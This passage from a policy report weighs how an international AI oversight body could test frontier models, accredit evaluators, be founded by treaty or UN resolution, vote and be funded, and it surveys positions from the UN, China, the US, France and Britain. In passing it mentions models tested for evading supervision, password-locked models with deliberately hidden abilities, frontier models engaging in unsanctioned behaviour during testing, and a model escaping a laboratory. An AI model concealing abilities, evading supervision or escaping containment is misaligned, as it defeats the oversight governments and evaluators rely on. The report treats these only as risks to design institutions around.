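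The Commission's signature makes up for some of this, because the AI Office has a legal right of access that the British and American institutes lack. But using that right is slower than being invited. A company that wants help with a new model will call the British or American institute weeks before release, while the AI Office may have to send a formal request and wait for the company's lawyers to answer. The institution would do best with both kinds of access, but when it launches it could count only on the AI Office's legal right.

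### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's two new bodies study and discuss AI, and neither of them tests models. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, after all 193 member states had promised closer cooperation in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

Under the founding resolution, A/RES/79/325, the Scientific Panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. The first members took office in February 2026 after a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They chose Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

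The resolution requires the Panel to write a yearly report that informs policy without prescribing it, and excludes military uses of AI from the Panel's work. The Panel has no right to question companies or examine their models, so it has to rely on published research and information that companies volunteer.

The Panel's first report, in July 2026, estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the Panel's evidence.

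The institution could use the Panel's work when choosing its capability thresholds. The Panel could explain, for instance, how reliably existing tests measure hacking ability. Someone else would have to decide what score should lead states to convene, and that decision is political as well as technical.

The Global Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations. More than 3,000 people came, including over 60 ministers. The agenda covered AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight.

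Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank help with building skills and infrastructure first. Most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked for the Panel to be free of outside pressure and said recent events had shown the importance of "timely information-sharing and cross-border preparedness". Neither speech proposed a new institution.

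Afterwards the co-chairs published a non-binding summary of the discussion. According to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, the summary's recurring themes included the gap between countries, protection of children and human rights, and international cooperation. The summary also recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills, particularly in developing countries. A government that wants the institution to concentrate on dangerous models would have to persuade many others that the institution would also help with these problems, or at least not take money from them.

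The Dialogue could be a good place for that argument, but it meets too rarely to handle an emergency. Each session lasts two days, and the next is in New York in May 2027. If a model had crossed a threshold a week after the Geneva meeting, states would have waited ten months to discuss it there. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe noted that it has a mandate for only one more session, whereas the Panel has three years. One speaker thought the UN's best role would be to coordinate existing bodies.

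### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Some of those bodies may come to compete. Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. It was still being set up in the summer of 2026. It may have fewer than 29 full members at first, because governments usually have to ratify such an agreement after signing it.

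China presents it as a way for countries to build their own AI capacity, in contrast to an exclusive club. Governments most wanted help with building capacity in the UN's consultation, but no Western country and few African ones signed. Some participants in the Brookings discussion thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. No description of it so far suggests that it will test frontier models.

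Chinese experts do plan to share testing elsewhere. At a UN summit in Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations around the world to pool their model evaluation capacity and benchmarking resources. The institution could invite the academy to run some tests alongside Singapore's institute and publish both sets of results. It would otherwise know very little about Chinese models before their release, although it could examine those whose developers publish the weights.

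### If the institution coordinated national institutes

The simplest arrangement would leave all testing to the national institutes. Before releasing a new model, a company in California, for example, would give access to the American government under the voluntary order and to the British institute under the company's agreement with it. It would also send the EU AI Office the report that the Code of Practice requires.

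The institution then divides the work. The British team tests the model's hacking ability, the Americans test whether it can help with biological weapons, and the AI Office tests whether it evades supervision. Singapore checks the model's restrictions in several Asian languages. By 25 March each team has sent in its results, and the institution gives governments a common summary. The company adds some protections and releases the model on schedule.

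This arrangement could start quickly and would need perhaps a few dozen staff at the institution. Its weakness is that the institution couldn't guarantee access to models or findings. If the company had no agreement with Singapore, the institution couldn't provide one, and the language tests wouldn't happen. The American team might classify its findings and report only that it had no objection. The summary would then lack the biological test results, and other governments would have to decide how far to trust the American team's statement.

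Some institutes would also insist on repeating each other's tests. This costs money, but it isn't all waste. Suppose one team has a 60 percent chance of finding a particular dangerous ability. The chance that at least one of three independent teams finds it is

1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94 percent

Real teams are less independent than that. Many use the same public benchmarks and software, so they can all miss the same problems. The institution could get more from repeat tests by reserving them for the worst risks and asking the second team to use different methods. One team is probably enough to test a model's Malay translations, but not to test whether it can attack hospitals.

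### If it accredited testers and countries accepted their results

Under the second arrangement, the institution would approve laboratories, and governments would accept the laboratories' findings without repeating the tests. On 1 March the Californian company picks an approved laboratory, perhaps Singapore's institute or a private firm. The laboratory spends 20 working days on the tests and issues a certificate on 26 March. Kenya, Canada and the EU accept it. The company deals with one tester instead of four and releases the model on 31 March.

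The company chose the tester, which creates a conflict of interest. The company will prefer a laboratory that works fast and finds little, and a private laboratory that wants its business again will know this. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, the German firm it paid to certify its quality controls, kept approving those controls. Poly Implant Prothèse knew about inspections in advance and hid the silicone before they took place.

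The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed in September by more than 100 researchers and others, says evaluators should have no ownership ties to AI companies, do no other significant business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These rules would exclude the worst conflicts of interest, but a company could still choose the most lenient evaluator. The institution could prevent that by assigning the evaluator and collecting the fee itself.

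The institution would also need to know whether a laboratory was competent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons regularly sends laboratories test samples containing unidentified chemicals, and they must do well in three consecutive rounds before it sends them real samples from an inspection. Each real sample goes to at least two of the laboratories that qualify. The AI institution could test laboratories with a model that has a deliberately hidden ability, like the password-locked models that researchers built in 2024. A laboratory that failed to find the ability would lose its approval until it did better.

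Governments are more willing to accept foreign certificates for ordinary products than for sensitive ones. About 30 countries recognise each other's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria, an agreement dating from the 1990s. In 2014 they limited automatic recognition for most products to the less demanding levels of testing. An AI agreement might follow the same pattern. Countries could accept each other's test results on languages and accuracy within a few years, while those with the means continued to do their own testing for cyberattack capabilities.

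A certificate would also cover only what the laboratory had tested. A post by Singapore's institute, summarised by the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes testing a model from testing the whole system around it. A model that passes on its own may behave differently once a company gives it a web browser and access to customers' email. The certificate would have to list such tools, and the company would need a new test when it added an important one.

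### If it tested models itself

The most ambitious arrangement would give the institution its own evaluators and computers. The Californian company would give the evaluators access to its model on 1 March, and they would run every test in the institution's standard. If they found on 20 March that the model could break into most hospital networks, the head of the institution could call states together the next day without waiting for a national institute to report.

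This arrangement would be the fastest in an emergency, and states with no testers of their own would have helped choose its staff. But it would also duplicate the most work, because the American, British and European testers would continue. No government would leave a question of national security entirely to an international body. The institution would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists and match salaries that AI companies have pushed very high. A laboratory the size of the British one would need more than 100 of these specialists.

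It would also put writing the standard, running the test and calling the meeting under one employer, though these jobs are better kept apart. If the test were faulty, the institution would have to admit that it had alarmed governments for nothing or missed a real danger. Outside scientists would need enough access to find such mistakes, the way METR found the miscounted survey in Anthropic's February report.

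The tests themselves are also dangerous. The UK institute's exercises had real victims, and *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were involved as well as Anthropic's. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so if a model escaped from the institution's laboratory and damaged a company, the owners might have nobody to sue unless member states had agreed to pay for such accidents.

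The hardest problem is that a developer's home state could block an evaluation. The US government held back Fable 5 in 2026, and it could also forbid a company to show an unreleased model to a laboratory with Chinese or Russian staff. The institution could promise to use only evaluators whom the home state accepted, but other members would then suspect that those evaluators had agreed not to look for certain things.

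The institution might still need a small laboratory of its own even if national institutes did most of the tests. The laboratory's staff could prepare the models with hidden abilities that the institution would use to examine other laboratories, and could repeat a test when two institutes disagreed. Neither job requires access to every new model, and both can begin with models that anyone can download. The institution could start by coordinating the institutes, then accredit them for particular tests as they showed they could do them reliably.

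### Countries without a testing institute

The Call's promise of trusted evaluation matters most to countries that have no institute. Eight of the launch signatories belong neither to the Network nor to the EU: Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Some have capable AI researchers, but none takes part when the existing institutes agree on their methods. Most of the world's governments are in the same position and usually have less money.

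Norway has started to draw on the UK institute for expertise it lacks. On 12 November its digitalisation minister signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK institute and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's AI body, are to share good practice on testing and exchange knowledge about advanced models. The statement creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources. It is still a good deal for Norway, which has more to offer in return than Moldova does because it is a rich ally with cheap electricity for data centres, a subject the two ministers also discussed.

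"Access to evaluation" can mean that a ministry receives another country's report, helps choose the questions, or runs the test itself. Receiving a report takes few resources, but the ministry must then trust the tester on everything, including what was worth testing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* records separately who designed each of the Network's joint tests and who could run the models, a distinction that matters a great deal to a country with few specialists.

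The multilingual exercise showed why outsiders can't do all the testing. A literal translation of an English threat may sound absurd in Kiswahili, so the model's refusal to answer it proves little. The teams concluded that translators had to adapt prompts to local culture and that graders needed clearer instructions. A country can contribute this cultural knowledge even if it owns no advanced chips. It could send two or three people to an existing institute for six months to help write the local tests and learn how the others work.

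Smaller teams also need to know which tests to skip. France's national institute advises evaluators with limited means to start from the decision a test should inform, and to run a light test first to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. For example, a health ministry that wants to use a chatbot in rural clinics should test its medical answers in the local language and leave testing for biological weapons risks to the institute in London. But the Network's guidance leaves open whether cheaper versions of standard tests are good enough, and it gives no help with interpreting results, the help an inexperienced ministry would most need.

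A shared regional institute would give small countries more independence. Canada's safety institute costs about C$10 million a year, so ten countries could share one of the same size for about C$1 million each. They would own the results and choose what to test. They would still have to ask companies for access to unreleased models, as Canada does, and a company that had already shown its model to the British and Americans might see little reason to show it to anyone else.

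## How the institution could be founded and governed

Ten countries could set up a shared testing institute with a short agreement between their ministries. An institution for all UN member states needs a firmer legal basis, which the Call does not specify. Governments have four main options. The quickest would give the institution little power, and the one that would give it the most would probably take years.

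### Four legal routes

| Route | Decision needed | What "UN-backed" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly | A majority of the votes cast, or two-thirds on important questions and the budget | Part of the UN, with UN staff and money |
| New treaty organisation | A negotiated text, then ratification by an agreed number of states | A separate body with a cooperation agreement, like the IAEA |
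| New mandate for an existing agency | A vote of the agency's members, and sometimes a treaty amendment | Part of the wider UN system, if the agency is |
| Organisation founded by a smaller group | The founders' agreement | At most a friendly resolution or observer status |

The "UN-backed body" described by Hindustan Times could fit any of these four routes. None of them can bind a state that stays outside, which only the Security Council can do. In 2004 the Council required every state to outlaw helping terrorists get weapons of mass destruction, even states that hadn't joined the relevant treaties. Any of its five permanent members could veto a similar resolution on AI.

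Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly create any subsidiary organs it thinks it needs, without ratification or a veto. The United Nations' *Article 22*, a study of how the Assembly has used this power, covers the Human Rights Council, created in March 2006 by 170 votes to 4. The United States voted against it and joined three years later. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, a new organ follows the rules for Assembly committees unless otherwise decided, so each member would have one vote and decisions would need a simple majority. Such an organ could publish standards and call meetings, but states could ignore both. The Assembly can also create largely autonomous bodies, such as the United Nations University. That form might suit a testing laboratory better than a committee of diplomats would.

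A treaty can give inspectors a legal right to enter member countries, which an Assembly resolution can't. Delegates negotiate the text, and each government then ratifies it under its own constitution. In the United States, this requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. The negotiators also choose how many ratifications bring the treaty into force. The IAEA's Statute needed 18, including at least three from five named nuclear powers, so no single country could hold it up. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs ratifications from all 44 countries on a list. It still lacks nine, including those of the United States, China and Russia, so it has not entered into force. An AI treaty that required both American and Chinese ratification would also let either country block it.

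Governments could give the work to an existing agency, which would already have a building, staff and members. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has 194 member states and runs a yearly AI summit. If an agency's treaty is broad enough, its members can add a new task by an ordinary vote, as the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization did in 1974 when it adopted standards against hijacking. Amending the treaty is much slower. In 1999 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed to enlarge its Board from 35 seats to 43, but by the mid-2020s too few governments had ratified the change for it to take effect. Even so, states have tended to adapt existing bodies instead of founding new ones, according to *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 literature review by Maas and Villalobos.

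A smaller group of states can found the institution without a treaty, as the G7 did with the Financial Action Task Force. The review describes Fischer and Wenger's proposal for a research hub that like-minded states would found, later open to everyone and perhaps link to the UN. Interpol grew in roughly this way. Police officials founded its predecessor in 1923, and Interpol now has 196 member countries, although no parliament ever ratified its constitution. The drawback is that states that join later have to accept rules they did not write.

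### Who could join

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts two approaches to membership. Western-led groups require members to share common values and accept having fewer members for the sake of cohesion. The organisation China proposed would admit states whatever their political system. The Call's signatories range from Denmark to Bahrain, so requiring shared political values would probably split them. A narrower condition, such as a promise to report serious incidents, would be easier for all of them to accept.

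Limiting membership to UN member states would leave out the EU and Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization admitted the EU alongside its member countries in 1991. The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. An AI institution could copy both arrangements.

### One standard under two voting rules

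Suppose the institution has 150 member states, and someone proposes a standard that gives outside evaluators 20 working days with every new frontier model before its release. Of the members, 110 support the standard and 40 oppose it. The opponents include five of the seven members that host the leading developers and chipmakers.

If each state has one vote, the standard needs two-thirds of the votes and passes easily. Suppose a board of 15 decides instead, with seven seats reserved for the host states and eight for members elected by the other states. If two host states and seven elected members vote in favour, the standard falls one vote short of two-thirds.

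| Who votes | For | Against | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 members | 110 | 40 | 100 | Adopted |
| Board of 15 | 9 | 6 | 10 | Rejected |

The five opponents are about 3 percent of the membership but a third of the board, so they need only one ally there to block the standard. Even if a vote of all members adopts it, the five will opt out if the rules allow that, as ICAO's do, and most frontier developers will be exempt. I would still prefer that result, because customers could see which governments had refused the tests. But host states that are outvoted too often may leave, and the institution would then lose whatever access they had given it.

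The Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects in poorer countries, has a voting rule that balances the power of those countries and its donors. When members can't reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 60 percent of the participating countries and of countries that provide 60 percent of the money, so neither group can pass a decision alone.

Founders who reserve seats for host states also have to define a host state. A list of named countries would become outdated, because a country can gain or lose a frontier developer within a few years. At the IAEA, the outgoing Board chooses who fills the reserved seats each year, which is more flexible but lets current members influence who replaces them.

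### Companies, money and capture

At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who all vote separately. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), companies pay to take part in technical work, but only states can amend the treaty. The ITU's arrangement would suit AI better, because frontier developers know the most about the tests but also gain the most from weak ones. Camelli and de Mooij want companies to take part, but warn that small states could have to negotiate with firms as well as governments. One proposal in *International AI Institutions* would give developers a fair hearing without a vote, by letting them challenge a public warning about their systems before an arbitration board.

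How members share the costs affects who has power. The General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue no new money from the UN's regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on donations and help from existing offices. Donors can choose what to pay for, and they can stop giving. Fixed dues are safer, but governments would have to agree on a formula. The International Maritime Organization bases its dues mainly on the size of each country's merchant fleet, so Liberia and Panama pay more than most rich countries.

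An AI institution could similarly charge states by computing power. By the Scientific Panel's figures, the United States would then owe about $75 million of a $100 million budget, compared with $22 million under the UN's own scale. Combined with the Global Environment Facility's voting rule, this would give the United States a veto, because the other members together would provide only about 25 percent of the money.

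A large payer can also put pressure on an institution's staff. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, campaigned to remove the organisation's director-general, José Bustani. Member states dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and an international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The head of an AI institution would face similar pressure if they could declare that a model had crossed a threshold. The founders could give the head one long term and allow dismissal only for stated misconduct, after an independent panel has checked the evidence. They could also bar senior staff from joining an AI company for a year or two after they leave.

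### What the published designs propose

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, divides the work among four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the science, much as the Scientific Panel now does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and share them, which could give countries a reason to accept the rules. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory, but companies might refuse it access to their models.

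The Governance Organization would cover the Call's standards and verification. None of the four bodies is designed to convene states in an emergency. Maas and Villalobos sorted 49 proposals into seven models, including one for stabilisation and emergency response, and found few proposals for that model. So the Call's signatories will find much less published advice on convening than on standards and verification. Both papers leave open whether governments should create new bodies or adapt existing ones.

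The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes putting an Executive Council in charge, consisting at first of the United States and China. Decisions would need both countries' agreement. The two countries would appoint the head of a technical body and pay the regular budget, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head could change the limits on training compute immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

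Other members could attend some debates if the Council invited them. They would have no vote, even on amendments, which would take effect once the Council agreed to them. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable.

This structure is fast and reflects where the most advanced developers are. But it would give none of the Call's launch signatories a vote at the start, and I doubt that many governments would accept amendments they had no say in. The 30-day rule is still worth copying. An institution with a broader board could let its head tighten a threshold immediately and require the board to confirm the change within 30 days.

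The designs from 2026 depend more on existing bodies. Camelli and de Mooij proposed a 24-month process within the Global Dialogue, with six months to set the agenda, a year of technical discussions and six months to finish a text for the General Assembly. The process would include a paper comparing an AI council, a coordination mechanism among UN agencies, and an observatory. If it had started when they published the plan in January 2026, the text would be ready in early 2028. The text's annexes would be non-binding frameworks.

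*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) proposes combining features of several organisations. It would base the monitoring of high-risk models on the IAEA and decision procedures on the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. The UN, the World Bank and regional development banks would channel money to poorer countries. Borrowing these features saves drafting time, but they may not fit together. Trade disputes often last years, while a dispute over whether a model has crossed a threshold may need to be settled in days.

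Belfield's plan, discussed earlier for its chip agreement, also includes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to build frontier AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares that plan with several others and finds that they all rely on technical tools that aren't yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips. A founding treaty that required such tools would be unworkable at first. It would be better to let members vote to add them later, without amending the treaty.

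### How long comparable bodies took

| Body or treaty | Starting point | Opened or took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network of safety institutes | Seoul statement, May 2024 | First meeting, November 2024 | 6 months |
| Financial Action Task Force | G7 summit, July 1989 | First recommendations, April 1990 | 9 months |
| UN Human Rights Council | World summit, September 2005 | First session, June 2006 | 9 months |
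| UN Scientific Panel | Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Members took office, February 2026 | 17 months |
| IAEA | Eisenhower's speech, December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| UN Convention against Corruption | Drafting committee, December 2000 | December 2005 | 5 years |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Working group, December 2008 | December 2014 | 6 years |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Working group, 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years |

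All the bodies in the top half started without a new treaty. An AI treaty that took as long as the IAEA's Statute, counting from the day of the Call, would enter into force in May 2030. Even then, the new agency might start with limited powers. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and the Additional Protocol came 40 years after the IAEA opened.

Having the UN's International Law Commission draft the AI treaty, as The Elders suggest, could be slower still. The Commission completed draft articles on states' immunity from foreign courts in 1991. The UN General Assembly adopted a convention based on them in 2004, but by the mid-2020s the convention still lacked the 30 ratifications it needed to take effect.

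### Whether a treaty would come too late

If the software tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling in length every four to seven months, as the Scientific Panel found, the growth over *t* months, with a doubling time of *d* months, would be

growth = 2^(t/d)

The tasks AI systems can complete would become roughly two to five times as long in the nine months it took to set up the Human Rights Council, and about 70 to 1,700 times as long in the 43 months the IAEA took. The trend is unlikely to hold exactly, but even the lower figure means that negotiators would be writing rules for systems very different from the ones they knew.

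Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research also suggest that a treaty could come too late. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft cited median estimates from 2028 to 2033. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its estimates earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, and now thinks AI that can replace the best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, a treaty on the IAEA's schedule would come more than two years too late, though it might arrive in time if the later estimates are right.

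Governments can also move much faster when they are frightened. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed the text of a partial ban on nuclear tests in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it was in force by October. But they had discussed a ban for years, and the treaty created no organisation and needed no inspectors. AI negotiators could hope for similar speed on a narrow promise. In September Amodei suggested to the Security Council that all countries could support a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Xinhua reported. An agency with inspection rights, a budget and a board would be much harder to agree on that quickly.

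A full treaty organisation therefore seems unlikely to be ready before AI can do most AI research. The treaty could still be useful, because governments would need common rules for the systems that came afterwards.

Several organisations have dealt with the delay by starting in a provisional form. A provisional civil aviation organisation opened in June 1945, almost two years before ICAO. The World Health Organization's interim commission helped Egypt get vaccines during a cholera epidemic in 1947, the year before the WHO was established. The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force, but the body preparing for it has built a worldwide network of monitoring stations and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force.

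A General Assembly resolution or a joint decision by the Call's signatories could create an interim AI body. Its staff could keep a register of incidents, run a 24-hour contact point, and draft the first thresholds. Thirty staff at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $7.5 million a year, or about $375,000 for each of the 20 launch countries. The body would have no right to enter a laboratory or see an unreleased model, so it would depend on what companies and safety institutes chose to share.

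Interim arrangements can also last much longer than planned. In 1948 governments began provisionally applying the GATT, a trade agreement, while they waited for an International Trade Organization. The US Congress never approved that organisation, and the provisional agreement ran until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. It still cut tariffs a great deal, so a long provisional period is not always a failure. For AI, though, governments might use the interim body as an excuse to avoid negotiating inspection rights. Its founders could guard against this by requiring it to close after three years unless members vote to renew it, with a draft treaty due before that vote.

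## Which governments, companies and campaigners support it, and what has happened since

An interim body would require little from the Call's signatories, but it would depend on information from American and Chinese developers. By early December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for much of what the Call contains, but the US government had rejected any global scheme to control AI. China had spoken in favour of UN oversight but had not signed the Call. No formal negotiation on the institution had begun.

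### The sponsors' case and France's signature

Most of the governments that signed the Call have no frontier developer in their country, so they are exposed to models they can't regulate. The Medicare breach put Australia in this position. A Kenyan or Norwegian law against careless testing would not apply to a laboratory in San Francisco, but an international body would give both countries some say in how the laboratory works.

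The leaders also present oversight as a condition for enjoying AI's benefits, in wording that seems borrowed from AI company employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July statement, which eventually gathered 1,386 signatures, says that "[t]o realize AI's potential, industry, government, and society" may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight. In the version of the leaders' statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the same three groups "must act now" to realise AI's potential, and the next sentence is about addressing risks and strengthening oversight. The drafters left out buying time, which was the main point of the employees' statement.

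According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 speeches in that week's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier. The speakers did not all want the same thing. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a few technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was more worried that AI would deepen inequality. Neither country signed at launch, but Lula's demand for regulation is at least as strong as the Call's.

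France's signature, a few days after the launch, mattered more than most because France was the first of the Security Council's five permanent members to sign. It also chaired the G7 in 2026 and is home to Mistral, one of the few sizeable AI developers outside the United States and China. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries needed the capacity to audit models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Verification by an international body would help with that. But Macron also said France intends to compete at the frontier, and he wants every region to have its own computing power and models, which would give the institution more laboratories to check.

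The next day, his foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council that AI should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks, and urged states to establish a global governance mechanism within the UN, Xinhua reported. This went further than the Call, which only asks states to explore one.

### The American refusal

Donald Trump spoke to the General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the Call appeared. He rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Global Times reported. He said his government would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, but promised to watch it closely and to keep America's lead safely and responsibly. Gold (2026) pointed out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" put him at odds even with Xi Jinping. Roytburg (2026)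 reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that it also put him at odds with the heads of two leading American AI companies, who were then on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

The policy predated the Call. In June Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, introduced a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative. Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him arguing that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He wanted free-market economies to form partnerships and contribute to new inventions instead of trying to control every part of the technology at home.

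Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason for a pause, which the Call does not ask for. He also warned against a drift toward global governance, and that objection does apply to the Call.

Washington has a serious reason to refuse, because American companies own most of the computing power that common rules would cover. They would bear most of the burden, and other governments would gain influence over them. But the administration evidently accepts some government oversight, since it has its own voluntary testing scheme and has held back an American model. It objects mainly to sharing control with foreigners. Even a right to opt out of standards, as in civil aviation, might not satisfy a president who rejects "any attempt".

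The United States is willing to make narrower arrangements. The Center on International Cooperation lists a limited US-China deal on AI incidents among that week's main developments. Such a deal lets the two governments exchange warnings without giving the other 191 UN members a vote.

### China's preference for the UN

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, took almost the opposite position to Kratsios. He warned major powers against using AI to pursue "digital hegemony" and called the technology "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted more open-source cooperation and said technology companies should submit to public regulation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

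China has acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, in 2023, it said the technology must not become a "runaway horse" (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). A week before the Call, Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with an updated list of risks and recommended countermeasures. But Chinese diplomats give at least as much attention to who gets access to AI, which matters to the developing countries whose support China wants.

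The UN suits China better than the G7, of which China is not a member. China can count on many friendly votes in the General Assembly and has a veto in the Security Council. The Call is addressed to UN member states, so working through the UN would be acceptable to China in principle. China may have stayed away because it is building its own World AI Cooperation Organization, or because it would not sign a text that a group of mostly Western governments had already written.

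China has also given up nothing so far by supporting oversight, because American opposition makes an agreement unlikely. Inspections would be a better test of that support, because the Chinese government, which summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the company's chips, would have to let foreigners examine data centres full of those chips.

Russia's deputy ambassador was more restrictive. He agreed that humans must control AI but said each state should choose its own controls, and that international dialogue had to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Under a consensus rule, a single government could block a standard that all the others supported.

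### Britain and the G20

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in the week of the Call that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, Stanciuc reported. Britain holds the presidency in 2027, after the United States. Unlike the G7, the G20 includes China, India, Brazil and Russia. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Five of the countries signed the Call at launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

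Britain's views are close to those of the signatories. Its foreign secretary told the Security Council that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and that people would get the full benefits only with regulation. Not signing might help Britain act as a neutral host, but Burnham may also have wanted to avoid annoying Trump.

The G20 has created a body without a treaty before. At the London summit in April 2009, which Britain chaired during the financial crisis, leaders set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate national regulators. The board has a small secretariat in Basel and reviews how well its members carry out agreed reforms, but it cannot compel them to act. An AI body of this sort could handle standards and perhaps convene governments, but it would have no right to enter a laboratory.

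The United States wanted an agreement in 2009. American opposition in 2027 would be a major obstacle, because the G20 normally works by consensus. The group did adopt a declaration at its Johannesburg summit in November 2025, although the United States boycotted the meeting and objected. Britain could try the same, but an AI agreement without the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would disappoint a host that had promised a global one.

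### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France used its presidency of the Council to hold the meeting, which Barrot chaired. The invited speakers were Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua gives the fullest account of what each asked for.

| Speaker | Main requests | Closest match in the Call |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting system | Incident reporting by governments |
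| Bengio | Agreements promoting AI that is safe by design | Standards, in part |
| Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Standards |
| Altman | Fast incident reports, and secure channels for sharing new vulnerabilities | Incident reporting by governments |
| Amodei | Systems that let states assess models and verify commitments | Verification |
| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control | Standards |
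| Amodei | Notification of incidents significant to global security | Incident reporting, and possibly convening |
| Amodei | Narrow bans, such as on using AI to develop biological weapons | None |
| Delangue | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, with full records of what agents did | Standards and incident reporting |
| Delangue | More use of open-source AI | None |

All four speakers wanted better incident reporting, but the Call gives that task to governments and regional organisations. Three asked for some form of common standards, and only Amodei asked directly for verification between states. None asked for states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, so the convening function had the least support from the people who would have to supply the warnings. Amodei's notification system could still provide the information for such a meeting.

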